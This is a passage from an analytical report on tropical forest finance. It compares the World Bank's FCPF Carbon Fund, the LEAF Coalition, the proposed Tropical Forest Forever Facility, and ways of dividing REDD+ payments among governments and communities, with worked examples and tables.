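The FCPF began with two funds. The Readiness Fund, now closed, helped countries prepare to take part in REDD+. The Carbon Fund, which opened in 2011, buys their results in six steps:

1. The country describes the region, the reference level and its plans in a programme document.
2. The fund admits the programme to its portfolio.
3. The country and the World Bank sign a purchase agreement that sets the number of tonnes and the price. The country must meet some further conditions before it takes effect.
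4. The country measures its emissions and submits a monitoring report.
5. An accredited outside auditor checks the report.
6. The country transfers the tonnes through the Bank's electronic registry, and the Bank pays.

The fund selected eighteen countries. Mexico, Nicaragua and Peru left, and the other fifteen signed agreements, according to the *Forest Carbon Partnership Facility Carbon Fund Annual Review 2024-2025* by Britain's energy department (DESNZ). Fiji later dropped out after failing to meet key requirements, Carbon Pulse reported in June 2026 (*Fiji exits World Bank carbon programme after failing to meet requirements*).

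On 1 July 2026 the fifteen contracts, still including Fiji's, covered 132.4 million tonnes and were worth $662 million, according to Forest Carbon Partnership Facility (2026). The fund had paid for 81.8 million tonnes, or 62 per cent, which comes to $409 million at $5 a tonne, up from $235 million a year earlier. Côte d'Ivoire, Indonesia and Vietnam had delivered everything they had agreed to sell, while Nepal had delivered 21 per cent and the Republic of the Congo nothing.

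The fund has more money than it needs for these contracts, but it lacks verified tonnes. By June 2025 donors had contributed $874.5 million, and DESNZ asked the Bank to estimate how much would be left at the end.

### East Kalimantan from signature to cash

East Kalimantan, an Indonesian province on Borneo, has the fund's largest contract. Indonesia had been receiving a readiness grant since 2011, and East Kalimantan became the pilot province in 2015, according to VOI's *Indonesia has the opportunity to receive 110 million US dollars from REDD+*. The later dates are:

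| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June 2019 | The period for measuring results begins |
| 27 November 2020 | Indonesia and the World Bank sign a contract for 22 million tonnes, worth up to $110 million |
| 31 December 2020 | The period for measuring results ends |
| November 2022 | The Bank pays an advance of $20.9 million |
| December 2025 | The Bank pays the remaining $89.1 million |

Indonesia received the advance while the auditor was still at work. The World Bank's *Indonesia Receives First Payment for Reducing Emissions in East Kalimantan* (2022) puts the advance at 13.5 per cent of the value of the reported reduction, which implies that Indonesia had reported about 31 million tonnes. The Forest Carbon Partnership Facility's *Indonesia Completes Delivery of Contracted Emission Reductions Under the FCPF* (2026) gives the final figure as 26.2 million tonnes. Indonesia may sell the 4.2 million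 tonnes that the contract did not cover.

The five-year wait made the price much less attractive. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the two payments were worth about $73 million at the end of 2020, or $3.30 a tonne.

The timing also makes it hard to credit the contract with the result. When the two sides signed, 17 of the 18 months of measured results had already passed. Officials may have acted earlier because they expected a contract, but clearing was falling across Indonesia in those years, to a record low by the government's count. The Forest Carbon Partnership Facility's *Indonesia Country Profile* (2024) gives East Kalimantan's reference level as 27.5 million tonnes a year. A reduction of 26.2 million tonnes in about a year and a half means emissions were more than 60 per cent below that level. Such a large fall before any money arrived suggests national policy or a generous reference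 level accounts for much of the measured reduction.

### Delays and the end of the fund

By June 2025 countries had submitted 22 monitoring reports, against a target of 31, and auditors had finished checking 15, against a target of 27. DESNZ blames the small number of qualified auditors, their inexperience and the complexity of the checks.

Some countries also had fewer tonnes to sell than they had expected. The Dominican Republic's contract shrank to 1.4 million tonnes after better data became available and its institutions took longer to set up than planned. Mozambique reported a negative result for its third period, which could cancel all 1.8 million tonnes from earlier periods if the auditor confirms it. The fund's reserve of about 22 million tonnes can cover that loss.

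The fund will run until December 2028, but none of its contracts covers results after December 2024. In its last four years it can only check and pay for earlier results. A government deciding in 2026 whether to license a plantation will earn nothing more from the fund by refusing.

The World Bank's successor programme is called SCALE (Scaling Climate Action by Lowering Emissions). Britain had wanted the rules of the Forest Carbon Partnership Facility (FCPF) to continue as an independent standard, but the Bank has no plans for one. Countries are to move to TREES, the standard that LEAF uses, and donors have set aside up to $4 million to help them. The Bank is already helping Côte d'Ivoire seek certification under TREES, according to the FCPF.

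Higher prices elsewhere also give countries a reason to leave. In 2025 Costa Rica still owed the fund 5.1 million tonnes, and it asked to deliver only 500,000 and sell the other 4.6 million on the carbon market. At $10 a tonne, it would earn $46 million from those sales instead of $23 million from the fund. The donors agreed to give up the tonnes they had contracted to buy. They had little reason to object, since one aim of the fund was to prepare countries for carbon markets.

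### LEAF's guaranteed price

LEAF's government members are Norway, Britain, the United States and South Korea. More than 30 companies have joined them, including Amazon, Bayer and H&M. Britain has committed £175 million, and another £25 million for technical help to forest countries. Emergent, an American non-profit, coordinates the coalition, signs the purchase agreements with forest governments and finds buyers for the credits.

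Governments encourage companies to buy by guaranteeing a minimum price. Norway promised to buy 1 million credits from Costa Rica at $10 each, according to NICFI's *Costa Rica*. If companies bid $12 for 600,000 of them, Costa Rica sells those to the companies and the other 400,000 to Norway, and earns $11.2 million. If no company bids, it still gets $10 million from Norway. The guarantee protects the country from weak demand while letting it keep the gain from higher bids. Norway spends more when companies buy fewer credits.

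A government with forests first sends LEAF a proposal, which outside experts assess. The government may then sign a letter of intent and later a purchase agreement. The LEAF Coalition lists 28 eligible proposals, ten letters of intent and five purchase agreements.

ART, which owns the TREES standard and keeps the registry, issues the credits. The government describes its forests, reference level and safeguards to ART in a registration document, and gives its results in a monitoring report. An independent auditor checks both. If ART approves the audit, it issues one credit for each tonne, after deductions for uncertainty and reversals. Emergent can then transfer the credits to the buyers.

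ART also works outside LEAF. According to the emissions-trading association IETA (2026), the Brazilian state of Tocantins expects about 21 million credits for 2020 to 2023 and has a commercial partner, Silvania, backed by the commodity trader Mercuria.

### Five agreements and one delivery

| Seller | Agreement signed | Maximum value | Delivery of TREES credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costa Rica | December 2023 | $14 million | more than 1 million credits |
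| Ghana | December 2023 | $50 million | none announced |
| Pará, Brazil | September 2024 | $180 million | none announced |
| Ecuador | by mid-2025 | not stated | none announced |
| Nepal | January 2026 | $55 million | none announced |

The values for the first two come from LEAF Coalition's *Costa Rica and Ghana Agree Landmark Deals to Supply Forest Carbon Credits* (2023), and Nepal's comes from Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises on Landmark Forest Protection Funding in Nepal* (2026). All three values depend on both delivery and demand. The Annapurna Express' *Nepal signs Emission Reductions Purchase Agreement with LEAF Coalition* values Nepal's deal at $40 million or more, which is what its 4 million tonnes would earn at $10 a tonne.

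LEAF expected to make its first payment in 2024. DESNZ's *Independent evaluation of the UK's contribution* (2025) found that no credits had changed hands by June 2025, against a target of six transactions by the end of 2024. The evaluators judged value for money weak and Emergent's operating costs high. They thought LEAF's designers had greatly underestimated the complexity of REDD+ and the political obstacles.

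Costa Rica then became the first country to deliver credits under LEAF. EDF's *Costa Rica becomes the first country in the world* calls this proof that public and private finance can work together at scale, and describes Ghana as "poised to follow". The sale proves that the contracts can lead to payment. But Costa Rica earned the credits between 2017 and 2019, before LEAF existed, so the sale cannot show that LEAF's offer changed how anyone treated forests.

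In November 2025 Côte d'Ivoire also signed an agreement with Emergent worth up to $23 million. The credits come from the World Bank's programme, not from ART (Latham & Watkins, *Latham Advises on Landmark Forest Protection Funding in Africa*, 2025).

### The dispute in Pará

The agreement with Pará is a better test of LEAF's incentives because more than half of the period it covers, 2023 to 2026, was still to come when the state signed. It covers about 12 million credits at $15 each, or about $180 million. Companies committed to buying 5 million of the credits, according to Latham & Watkins, the law firm that advised Emergent, so $75 million of the total is reasonably firm. e-mc2.gr's *Amazon state that will host COP30 strikes “largest carbon credit sale in history”* reported that the governments promised to buy some of the rest if companies did not.

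Federal prosecutors asked a court to suspend the contract. They argued that Pará had not properly consulted the affected communities and that a 2024 Brazilian law bans the sale of carbon credits before they exist. The state replied that it had signed only a "pre-agreement", which would take effect once there were credits to sell (Climate Home News, *Pará’s Amazon forest carbon deal in doubt*). On 9 June 2025 the court refused to suspend the contract while the case continued, the state's news agency reported (Nascimento, 2025, *Federal Court denies request to suspend REDD+ fundraising contract in Pará*). In February 2026, ART accepted Pará's registration document and its monitoring report for 2023, which allowed the audit to go ahead.

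The legal question matters for any scheme of this kind because a promise to buy, made in advance, can influence what a government does during the years the payment would cover. If the law allows a sale only after the credits exist, the government has to protect the forest first and hope that somebody will buy.

### Price, risk and waiting time

| | World Bank fund | LEAF |
|---|---|---|
| Price per tonne | $5 | at least $10, and $15 in Pará |
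| Source of the money | donors | companies and four governments |
| Maximum contract value | $662 million | $299 million, without Ecuador |
| Value delivered | about $409 million | little more than $10 million |
| From result to payment | two years for East Kalimantan's advance, five for the rest | at least five and a half years for Costa Rica |

In both schemes the country bears most of the risk that it will have nothing to sell. It pays for rangers and monitoring years before the buyer pays it, and it receives nothing if clearing rises or the auditor rejects its figures. Advances, which LEAF also offers, move part of that risk to the buyer.

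The schemes differ more in how they share the risk of price changes. The World Bank's contract protects a country completely if the market price falls below $5, but the country needs the donors' consent to benefit from a higher price. Under LEAF, the country benefits from a higher price automatically, but the guarantee may cover only part of its credits. If a country delivers 4 million credits, governments have guaranteed 1 million at $10, and companies want none, the country earns $10 million and has 3 million unsold credits. It would have earned $20 million by selling all 4 million at the World Bank's fixed price of $5.

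### Whether companies are buying permission to pollute

Environmental groups objected in 2005 that forest credits would let companies pay to pollute. For example, a company that could cut its emissions by 1 million tonnes at $50 a tonne might instead buy 1 million LEAF credits at $10 each and call itself carbon-neutral. It would save $40 million and emit as much as before. The climate would be worse off unless every credit represented a real and lasting one-tonne reduction that would not have happened without the payment.

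The LEAF Coalition replies that it accepts only buyers who purchase credits in addition to making deep cuts in their own and their suppliers' emissions. On this view, the credits pay for forest protection that would otherwise lack money, and buyers would not have cut emissions further without the credits.

This is a good answer if somebody enforces the rule. DESNZ found limited transparency about what the companies had committed to, and a governance structure that favoured them over the forest governments. The limited transparency makes it hard for an outsider to check whether a company would have cut its own emissions more without the credits. An inflated reference level also does more harm if a company subtracts the credits from its own emissions than if it says only that it helped pay for forest protection.

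The World Bank's fund began as a way for donors to pay for results, so the problem hardly arose until countries could sell their surplus tonnes. In the year to June 2025, Costa Rica sold 100,000 surplus tonnes to a company in the LEAF Coalition, the first such sale. When the donors released Costa Rica's other 4.6 million tonnes, the country promised to apply LEAF's rules for buyers to them.

### Counting each tonne once

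A country with several buyers could sell the same tonne twice. Ghana offered credits for 2017 to 2019 under TREES, but its World Bank contract covers results from 11 June 2019. The fund paid for 972,456 tonnes from that date to the end of the year. Emergent (2022) told potential buyers that Ghana had already committed some of its 2019 credits to the fund. Ghana has to leave those tonnes out of its other sales.

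Registries give each credit a serial number and cancel the credit after use. This prevents a second sale of the same credit, but it doesn't stop someone from registering the same tonne in another system under a new number. Linking the registries would make such duplicates easier to find. DESNZ mentions links from the World Bank's registry to ART's and Verra's, but presents them as a way to raise more finance.

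Private projects can also overlap with a state's programme. If Pará reduces its emissions by 10 million tonnes and projects inside the state have sold 1 million of them, the state should sell only 9 million. Arrangements for dividing the tonnes this way are called nesting, and IETA reports that Pará has been working on its rules.

The last possible overlap is with the host country's own climate target. According to ReliefWeb, Ghana can count its verified reductions towards its target under the Paris Agreement. If an airline or a foreign government counts the same tonnes, the Paris rules require the host to add them back to its own emissions (a corresponding adjustment). Suppose a country has a target of 60 million tonnes, emits 58 million and sells 5 million to an airline. It must report 63 million, so it misses its target by 3 million. If it has to make up the shortfall with cuts at $30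 a tonne, it spends $90 million after earning $50 million from selling credits at $10 a tonne.

The Paris rules do not require this adjustment when a company buys credits for a voluntary pledge. The country can count the reduction towards its target while the company subtracts the same reduction from its own emissions. A country that would have met its target anyway loses nothing by this. But if counting the forest reductions lets the country skip cuts elsewhere, the company's emissions are no longer offset, even though both sets of accounts appear to balance.

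## The Tropical Forest Forever Facility: paying by the hectare

The World Bank's fund and LEAF both pay for each tonne by which emissions fall below a reference level, so their buyers rely on an estimate of how much forest a country would otherwise have cleared. The Tropical Forest Forever Facility (TFFF) needs no such estimate, because it is meant to pay each country a yearly sum for every hectare of tropical forest still standing, with a large deduction for each hectare lost. Brazil proposed it at the UN climate conference in Dubai in 2023, according to Carbon Brief's *COP30*, and launched it in Belém on 6 November 2025. It has not paid any country yet.

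### Borrowing to pay for forests

Unlike donors to the older funds, who gave their money away, the TFFF's sponsors will mostly lend theirs. *Fondo para proteger los bosques tropicales cumple un año* (Koop, 2026) describes the full-size plan, in which governments and foundations lend $25 billion for several decades and private investors lend another $100 billion by buying the fund's bonds. The fund invests the $125 billion in assets that pay more interest than it owes its lenders, such as the bonds of governments and companies in emerging markets. After the fund has paid its lenders, forest countries get what is left.

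The interest rates in this example are invented, but they show how the plan could work:

| Item | Rate | Billion dollars a year |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings on $125 billion | 7.6% | 9.5 |
| Interest to private investors on $100 billion | 4.5% | −4.5 |
| Interest to sponsors on $25 billion | 4% | −1.0 |
| Left for forest countries | | 4.0 |

A commentary in the Norwegian outlet Energi og Klima, *Milliarder til verdens regnskoger*, gives $4 billion a year as the target for a fully funded facility. The facility could cover more than a billion hectares of forest in over 70 countries, so the payment is about $4 a hectare a year.

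The fund pays forest countries only after it has made its repayments and interest payments to investors, and the payment per hectare falls if too little remains, according to an article excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *COP30*. If the portfolio in the example earned 6.6 per cent instead of 7.6, the fund would lose $1.25 billion of income and the forest payments would shrink by 31 per cent. If it earned 4.4 per cent, forest countries would get nothing.

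If the investments lose value, the sponsors bear the loss first. allAfrica's *Banking On Forests* describes their $25 billion as a "cushion" for private lenders. The portfolio could lose a fifth of its value before those lenders lost any of the money they put in.

The cushion has a cost, because risky bonds pay high interest partly to make up for defaults. If defaults cost the portfolio 1.5 per cent a year, the 7.6 per cent return would become 6.1 per cent, and the money for forests would fall to about $2.1 billion. A sponsor that lends cheaply and takes the first losses subsidises the forest payments even if it is eventually repaid in full.

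### The payment rule

A country qualifies only if it loses less than 0.5 per cent of its forest a year. The facility's designers published the following deductions in August 2025:

- If a country loses less than 0.3 per cent of its forest, each cleared hectare cancels the payment for 100 hectares, or $400.
- If it loses between 0.3 and 0.5 per cent, each cleared hectare cancels the payment for 200 hectares.
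- Each hectare degraded by fire cancels the payment for 35 hectares, or $140.

These figures could still change. The facility's board adopted a charter in July 2026 but is still preparing an operations manual, and Koop reports that negotiators have not settled how to monitor and penalise degradation.

For a country in the lowest band, the formula is:

payment = $4 × (standing hectares − 100 × cleared hectares − 35 × burnt hectares)

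Suppose a country has 50 million hectares of forest and clears 100,000 of them in a year, or 0.2 per cent. The deduction is 10 million hectares, so the country receives $160 million instead of $200 million. If fire degrades another 20,000 hectares, the country loses a further $2.8 million.

Without fires, the same country would receive:

| Hectares cleared | Share of forest | Payment |
|---|---|---|
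| none | 0% | $200 million |
| 100,000 | 0.2% | $160 million |
| 149,000 | just under 0.3% | $140 million |
| 151,000 | just over 0.3% | $79 million |
| 200,000 | 0.4% | $40 million |
| 250,000 | 0.5% | nothing |

The table assumes that the higher deduction applies to every hectare cleared, which would bring the payment to zero exactly at the eligibility limit. Under that assumption, clearing an extra 2,000 hectares around the 0.3 per cent line costs the country $61 million. Satellite estimates can easily be wrong by more than that, so a country near the line would have a strong interest in which map the facility used. If the higher deduction applies only to the hectares beyond 0.3 per cent, the payment does not drop suddenly, and a country that clears 200,000 hectares still gets $100 million.

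### One rule for every country

Under this formula, a government has no reference level to inflate. It cannot earn more by averaging over years of heavy clearing, predicting a surge, or planning a road to show that its forest is under threat. Past clearing slightly reduces the payment because the lost hectares no longer count, whereas in the Amazon Fund past clearing raised Brazil's latest reference level.

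Countries that kept their forests earn much more under the facility than they would if payments were based on their historical average rate of deforestation. A country with 18 million hectares of forest and a yearly loss of 0.056 per cent, roughly Guyana's position when it began working with Norway, would earn about $68 million a year, compared with at most $6 million if payments were based on Guyana's own past average.

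Plans for the Planet's *First TFFF pledges since COP30 but the UK keeps things interesting* (2026) reports that a June 2026 policy paper from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research favours this approach. The policy paper argues that one public benchmark for every country is more credible than negotiated baselines, and treats the TFFF as the leading example.

Governments can still argue about what counts as forest. Argus Media reports that the plan sets a minimum canopy cover of 20 to 30 per cent. A country with open woodland gains hectares if it can use the lower figure. Loggers could thin a forest from 90 to 40 per cent canopy cover without removing it from the count, and the deduction for degradation would not apply because it covers only fire. Devex's *Brazil's forest finance plan takes shape ahead of COP30* reports that campaigners and donors considered this inadequate but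 could not agree on a better measure, so a technical committee will keep reviewing it.

Countries may submit data from their own satellite systems if these meet the facility's criteria, according to Inesc (2025), a Brazilian policy institute. Norway's environment minister, Sigrun Aasland, told Energi og Klima that the systems would be independently assessed. The assessment makes large errors less likely, but a country still gains at least $400 for each hectare of clearing it fails to report.

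The rule is also open to bargaining. The board's members are Brazil, Indonesia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Norway, Germany, France and the Netherlands. The first three could receive payments, and the charter requires the board to seek equal numbers of forest countries and sponsors as it grows. Forest countries will therefore help decide the thresholds and deductions that apply to them. A single rule is at least easier for outsiders to examine than dozens of separate reference levels, and a change that suits one country would usually also increase what the sponsors pay to others.

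### Four dollars against the value of farmland

A flat payment covers a lot of forest that nobody was about to clear. The country with 50 million hectares receives $160 million a year without changing anything, and would gain only another $40 million by stopping all clearing. In REDD+ terms, most of the payment is not additional. But nobody can use the payments to offset emissions, because the TFFF does not issue carbon credits.

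A landholder would not give up farm income for $4 a hectare a year. The cheap farmland in the earlier examples, worth $2,000 a hectare, earns $200 a year at a 10 per cent return, and the oil palm plantation earned $500.

If the government, which receives the payment, lets somebody clear one more hectare, it loses $400 at once and $4 a year from then on, with the yearly losses worth about $40 today. That $440 total comes to $1.20 per tonne of carbon dioxide, at 367 tonnes a hectare. A REDD+ buyer paying $5 a tonne would offer $1,833 for the same hectare. In the earlier example, protecting a hectare of cheap land cost the state $667 in enforcement and lost tax, so avoiding the $440 loss would not by itself cover the state's costs.

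The country could still afford to protect the land, since stopping all 100,000 hectares of clearing would cost the state about $67 million at that rate, much less than the $160 million it already receives. The facility could therefore greatly help a government that wants to save its forests but lacks the money, though it gives a reluctant government a much weaker reason to act.

A uniform rate also doesn't reflect differences in the pressure to clear forest. A $440 penalty may be more than enough to deter clearing in remote forest with no road, but it is far too low for land that would be worth $5,000 under oil palm.

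Countries that are losing forest quickly may get no payment, even if they slow the loss. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has 99.7 million eligible hectares and could earn up to $399 million a year, according to Plant-for-the-Planet's *Mapping the TFFF*. But it lost about 700,000 hectares in 2024, and its three-year average loss is above the 0.5 per cent limit, so it would get nothing. It would still get nothing if it reduced the loss to 550,000 hectares.

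To earn about $279 million, the country would have to cut its forest loss to just below 0.3 per cent, or 299,000 hectares. The payment would be roughly $700 for each hectare of clearing it avoided that year. If it had been losing 0.7 per cent every year, it would also have to stay at the lower rate for two years before its three-year average fell below the limit.

### Market risk and governance

Many environmental groups oppose the facility. Global Forest Coalition's *The Clock is Ticking for TFFF* (2026) calls it a false solution, citing its reliance on private investment and on the debt of poorer countries, and its "dubious governance". The paper says 205 organisations signed a statement against the facility at the Belém conference.

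Yasmin Henrique, writing for the Brazilian outlet Mídia Ninja, objects that private investment would expose conservation to market swings. The payment rule makes this more serious, because when the payment falls below $4 a hectare, the deduction for clearing also falls, to the value of 100 hectares at the lower rate. If the fund's investments left nothing for forests one year, a country would lose no payment that year by clearing more. Such a year could well coincide with a debt crisis in the forest countries, when their governments would be most tempted by income from timber or farming.

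The objection about debt is that poorer countries would help to pay for their own reward. In the example with invented interest rates, borrowers pay the fund $9.5 billion a year, of which forest countries get 42 per cent and lenders get the rest. A country that had sold bonds to the fund could pay it more in interest than it received for its forest. The objection is fair if the whole payment is described as a transfer from rich countries to poor ones. But the borrowers would probably have sold those bonds to somebody else, and another large buyer might lower their interest rates a little.

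Supporters have answers to some of these criticisms. Mauricio Voivodic, head of the conservation group WWF in Brazil, told Koop that the facility was not infallible when it launched, but that waiting to fix every weakness first could waste many years. Argus reports that the fund will exclude investments in coal, peat, oil and gas. Twelve institutional investors, including the asset managers PIMCO and Schroders, have published a letter of support, although it does not oblige them to buy any bonds.

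On governance, TFFF (2026) points to equal representation for sponsors and forest countries, and to an advisory council for indigenous peoples and local communities, who are to receive at least 20 per cent of the payments. The council's chair can attend board meetings but not vote. The sponsors do not yet have a complete answer on market risk, and Aasland said in November 2026 that Norway was still working to clarify it.

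### The $10 billion threshold

The facility launched with $6.7 billion in pledges, about a quarter of the $25 billion its backers sought from sponsors. They then set a target of $10 billion by the end of 2026. If they met it and private investors added four dollars for each sponsor dollar, the fund would start with $50 billion instead of $125 billion.

Pledges have come slowly. Britain was expected to announce a £400 million loan in June 2026, but its finance minister reportedly blocked it, and the government did not announce it until September. The Netherlands pledged $500 million in October. At the UN climate conference in Turkey on 11 November, Brazil's environment minister put the total at $7.8 billion, according to Carbon Brief's *Forest funding pledges fall short* (2026). The only new money at the forest summit that day was $88 million from philanthropies. Four days later Canada offered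 up to C$560 million (about US$392.5 million), according to EconoTimes' *Canada Commits Up to C$560 Million to Tropical Forest Facility* (2026). By 18 November Aasland put the total at about $8.4 billion.

Norway has made the largest pledge, a conditional loan of up to $3 billion. *Q&A Tropical Forest Forever Facility (TFFF)*, from Norway's Ministry of Climate and Environment, says that sponsor countries must raise at least $10 billion by the end of 2026 and that Norway will provide no more than 20 per cent of the total. The risk must also be acceptable, and Norway's parliament must approve the loan.

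The 20 per cent limit makes the gap larger than the published totals suggest. Those totals appear to include Norway's full $3 billion, but Norway could lend only $2 billion of a $10 billion total. The other sponsors would have to supply the remaining $8 billion, and by mid-November they had pledged about $5.4 billion. On that reading, the facility was $2.6 billion short rather than $1.6 billion. Norway would lend the full $3 billion only if the total reached $15 billion.

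Indonesia's pledge of $1 billion is also conditional, as the country will invest once Brazil "moves forward with its own contribution". Such conditions protect a sponsor from being the only one to pay, but if one sponsor withdraws, others may follow.

A smaller fund would also weaken the incentive to protect forests. At the interest rates in the example, $50 billion would leave $1.6 billion a year for forests, or $1.60 a hectare if all billion hectares qualified. The country with 50 million hectares would receive $64 million instead of $160 million, and would lose $160 instead of $400 for each hectare cleared. Mongabay's *Brazil's forest fund faces a slow takeoff at COP30 despite initial support* (2025) reports that policy analysts warned a smaller fund could fail to keep up with the pressures behind deforestation.

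The money will also arrive gradually. Norway plans to pay out its loan in stages until 2035 and expects full repayment by 2075. The Netherlands will spread its contribution over ten years. According to Koop, the facility should begin operating in 2027 and is not expected to pay forest countries before 2028.

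## Who receives the money within a country

Like most REDD+ buyers, the Tropical Forest Forever Facility will pay governments, but ranchers, farmers and companies do most of the clearing. Suppose a buyer pays a treasury $5 a tonne, or $1,833 for a hectare left standing, and the treasury spends it on schools. A rancher who could turn that hectare into pasture worth $2,000 gains nothing by leaving it alone, so he still has the same reason to clear it.

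The government can dissuade someone from clearing forest by paying him, sending inspectors or changing the rules on land and credit. Inspectors and credit rules can work even if he receives no money. The most effective use of a forest payment may therefore differ from the fairest, which might be to compensate people who lose income or to reward those who never cleared much forest.

### Rules for dividing a payment

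Luttrell, Loft and colleagues (2013), in *Who Should Benefit from REDD+?*, studied policy debates in six countries and plans at 21 project sites, and found six competing arguments about who deserves the money. To compare them, suppose a province receives $10 million for reducing clearing, and four groups claim it:

- A ranching company owns 60 per cent of the titled forest. It made 80 per cent of the reduction and gave up $4 million of income.
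- Two thousand poor smallholder families, who have no legal title, made the other 20 per cent and gave up $2 million.
- Indigenous villages, with 500 poor families, own 40 per cent of the titled forest and have never cleared much of it. They spent $500,000 on patrols.
- The forest agency spent $1.5 million on inspectors.

If the province applied one rule alone, the groups would receive these sums, in millions of dollars:

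| Rule | Company | Smallholders | Indigenous villages | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay those who bear the cost | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Pay those with legal title | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Pay those who have long protected the forest | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Pay those who stopped clearing | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Pay those who made others stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Pay poor families equally | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 |

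Only the cost rule fully compensates every group. It also leaves $2 million over, which the province could divide by any of the other rules. Luttrell and colleagues found that few debates separated repaying costs from sharing a surplus. The cost rule is difficult to apply because the province has to find out what each group gave up, and every group gains by exaggerating its losses.

Paying by legal title tends to favour large firms. At Katingan, an Indonesian project site, the timber and oil palm concessions were legal while small-scale logging was not, so small loggers would have lost their income and received no compensation.

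Paying those who stop clearing gives the strongest incentive, but it rewards the people who were clearing the most. In a survey by Luttrell's group, many Brazilian officials, campaigners and researchers opposed rewarding large companies, and Indigenous respondents objected to paying "criminals". Paying people who have long protected the forest avoids this problem, but the company and the smallholders in the example would have no financial reason to stop clearing.

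### Four national arrangements

| Arrangement | Basis for payment | Money | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Fund | approved projects | $546 million approved by September 2015 | seven years after Norway's agreement |
| Guyana's villages | number of residents | about $69 million, 2023 to 2025 | from three months after the Hess deal |
| East Kalimantan | 65% performance, 25% responsibility, 10% reward | $110 million for the whole programme | reached Indonesia two to five years after the results |
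| Costa Rica | hectares of protected forest | $45.2 million transferred to the state in four years | yearly payments to landholders |

The Amazon Fund makes grants to public agencies, states and organisations. Its first 75 projects averaged $7.3 million, and much of Norway's money was still unspent in 2015. Grants can pay for inspectors or land registration, but ranchers receive nothing for keeping their trees. The donors rejected Brazil's 2019 plan to compensate some landowners.

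Guyana promises Amerindian villages 15 per cent of its carbon revenue and spends the rest on national priorities. Its receipts fell from $150 million in 2023 to $87.5 million in 2024, according to Kaieteur News (2024). But the government paid the villages $23.27 million in 2024, about 27 per cent of that year's receipts, and promised the same sum for 2025, according to News Room's *Billions more for Indigenous communities from carbon credit payments* (2025). The next payment was only G$2.5 billion (about US$12 million), according to NCN Guyana, although Carbon Pulse's *Guyana sees boom year for J-REDD+ revenues with nearly $200 mln income* (2026) put that year's revenue at about $196 million. Payments to the villages since 2023 still totalled roughly $81 million, well above 15 per cent of the $353 million the country had earned by June 2026.

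Guyana's government divides the money among villages by population. Before a village can withdraw its share, residents must endorse a spending plan at a meeting and send the government the minutes, according to Caribbean National Weekly's *Guyana's Amerindian communities to begin receiving funds from sale of carbon credits*. The village of Kako received $114,000 in March 2023 and had a week to decide how to use it, a resident told Mongabay in *A new mall for the village* (2025). It built a mall with 12 shops, one of which was open in July 2024, according to Global Voices' *A new mall for the village* (2024).

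In Guyana Times' *Earnings from sale of Guyana's carbon credits hit US$353M*, Pradeepa Bholanath, a senior government climate official, counts almost 3,000 village projects, including bakeries and day-care centres. She considers the villages' freedom to choose them one of the programme's biggest successes. Watkins (2026), in *Rupununi Village Carbon Money Needs Markets*, objects that nobody outside the villages can see how they carry out their plans or whether the projects work. The money has little direct effect on clearing, because a village's share depends on its population, not on what happens to its forest. The gold miners behind the 2012 peak in clearing also get nothing for stopping.

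In East Kalimantan, the money goes from a national fund agency to the province, then to seven districts, one city and the communities. The Forest Carbon Partnership Facility explains that village governments handle much of the local distribution because many residents have no official land title. The World Bank pays $5 a tonne. Several levels of government, companies and communities share the $3.25 that rewards performance, so a village that clears less forest receives only a small part of the $5.

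VOI's *East Kalimantan Provincial Government Distributes IDR 69 Billion Carbon Emission Compensation Funds* describes a distribution worth a little over a fifth of the World Bank's $20.9 million advance. World Rainforest Movement calculates that about 7 per cent of the advance was to go to intermediary organisations, which it considers a conflict of interest because some of them had helped to design the programme. Intermediaries may pass money on, so the 7 per cent does not measure the cost of administration. East Kalimantan Provincial Government (2025) asked for public comments on a revised plan that drew on lessons from the first distribution.

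Costa Rica comes closest to paying the people who decide what happens to the trees. Its law forbids converting forest to other uses, and since the 1990s the country has also paid landholders to protect their forest. A summary published by Indonesia's Ministry of Forestry lists payments for 687,538 hectares of private land between 2021 and 2024, and for 130,255 hectares in Indigenous territories between 2022 and 2024. The payments for private land benefited more than 21,500 people. An independent auditor checks the results of two state agencies before the programme transfers money to the state.

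The $45.2 million transferred is 87.5 per cent of the programme's resources. The rest may include money not yet paid, as well as administrative costs. The transfers come to at most $55 for each hectare listed, far more than the $4 a hectare that the Tropical Forest Forever Facility plans to pay. People who own no land can benefit only indirectly. Women own about 10 per cent of Costa Rica's properties and make up 21 per cent of the recipients.

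Figures on overheads are clearer for some small projects. One Tanzanian plan in Luttrell and colleagues' study assigned 83 per cent of the money to the owners of traditional forest reserves and the other 17 per cent to village governments, local associations and the militias that patrol the reserves.

### The facility's 20 per cent

The Tropical Forest Forever Facility reserves 20 per cent of its payments for Indigenous peoples and local communities, which at the full rate is 80 cents for each eligible hectare in the country. The country in the earlier example, with 50 million hectares of forest and a payment of $160 million, would owe them $32 million. If they looked after 10 million hectares, they would receive $3.20 per hectare, which could help to pay for patrols.

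If a country like Guyana received about $68 million a year, the 20 per cent share would be about $13.6 million. Guyana's villages received more than that from carbon sales in both 2023 and 2024. The rule guarantees communities a share, but the government can decide whether any of the other 80 per cent reaches the farmers and companies that might clear forest.

### Who owns the carbon

A community may own its trees without having a right to the money from carbon credits. Luttrell and colleagues distinguish ownership of the carbon in the trees from the right to profit by selling credits. In 2013, none of the six countries they studied had a national law on carbon rights. The Brazilian states of Amazonas and Acre had claimed these rights, regardless of who held the land. In Tanzania, villages with registered forest reserves were entitled to the revenue, but some national officials resisted this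 because they thought the whole country should benefit.

A government may also need other groups' agreement before it sells credits. Under international standards, Indigenous peoples have a right to free, prior and informed consent, which means they can accept or refuse a project on their lands before it begins, through institutions they have chosen.

Guyana's credits cover all 18 million hectares of its national forest. This includes about 3.5 million hectares of titled Indigenous land and at least as much untitled traditional land, according to *ART's Controversial Certification of Carbon Credits to the Government of Guyana* (Amerindian Peoples Association, Forest Peoples Programme and Rainforest Foundation US, 2024). The titled land is about 19 per cent of the forest, and the two together are at least 39 per cent. The 15 per cent of revenue promised to the villages is therefore less than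 their share of the forest by area, even if only titled land counts.

### The complaint against Guyana's credits

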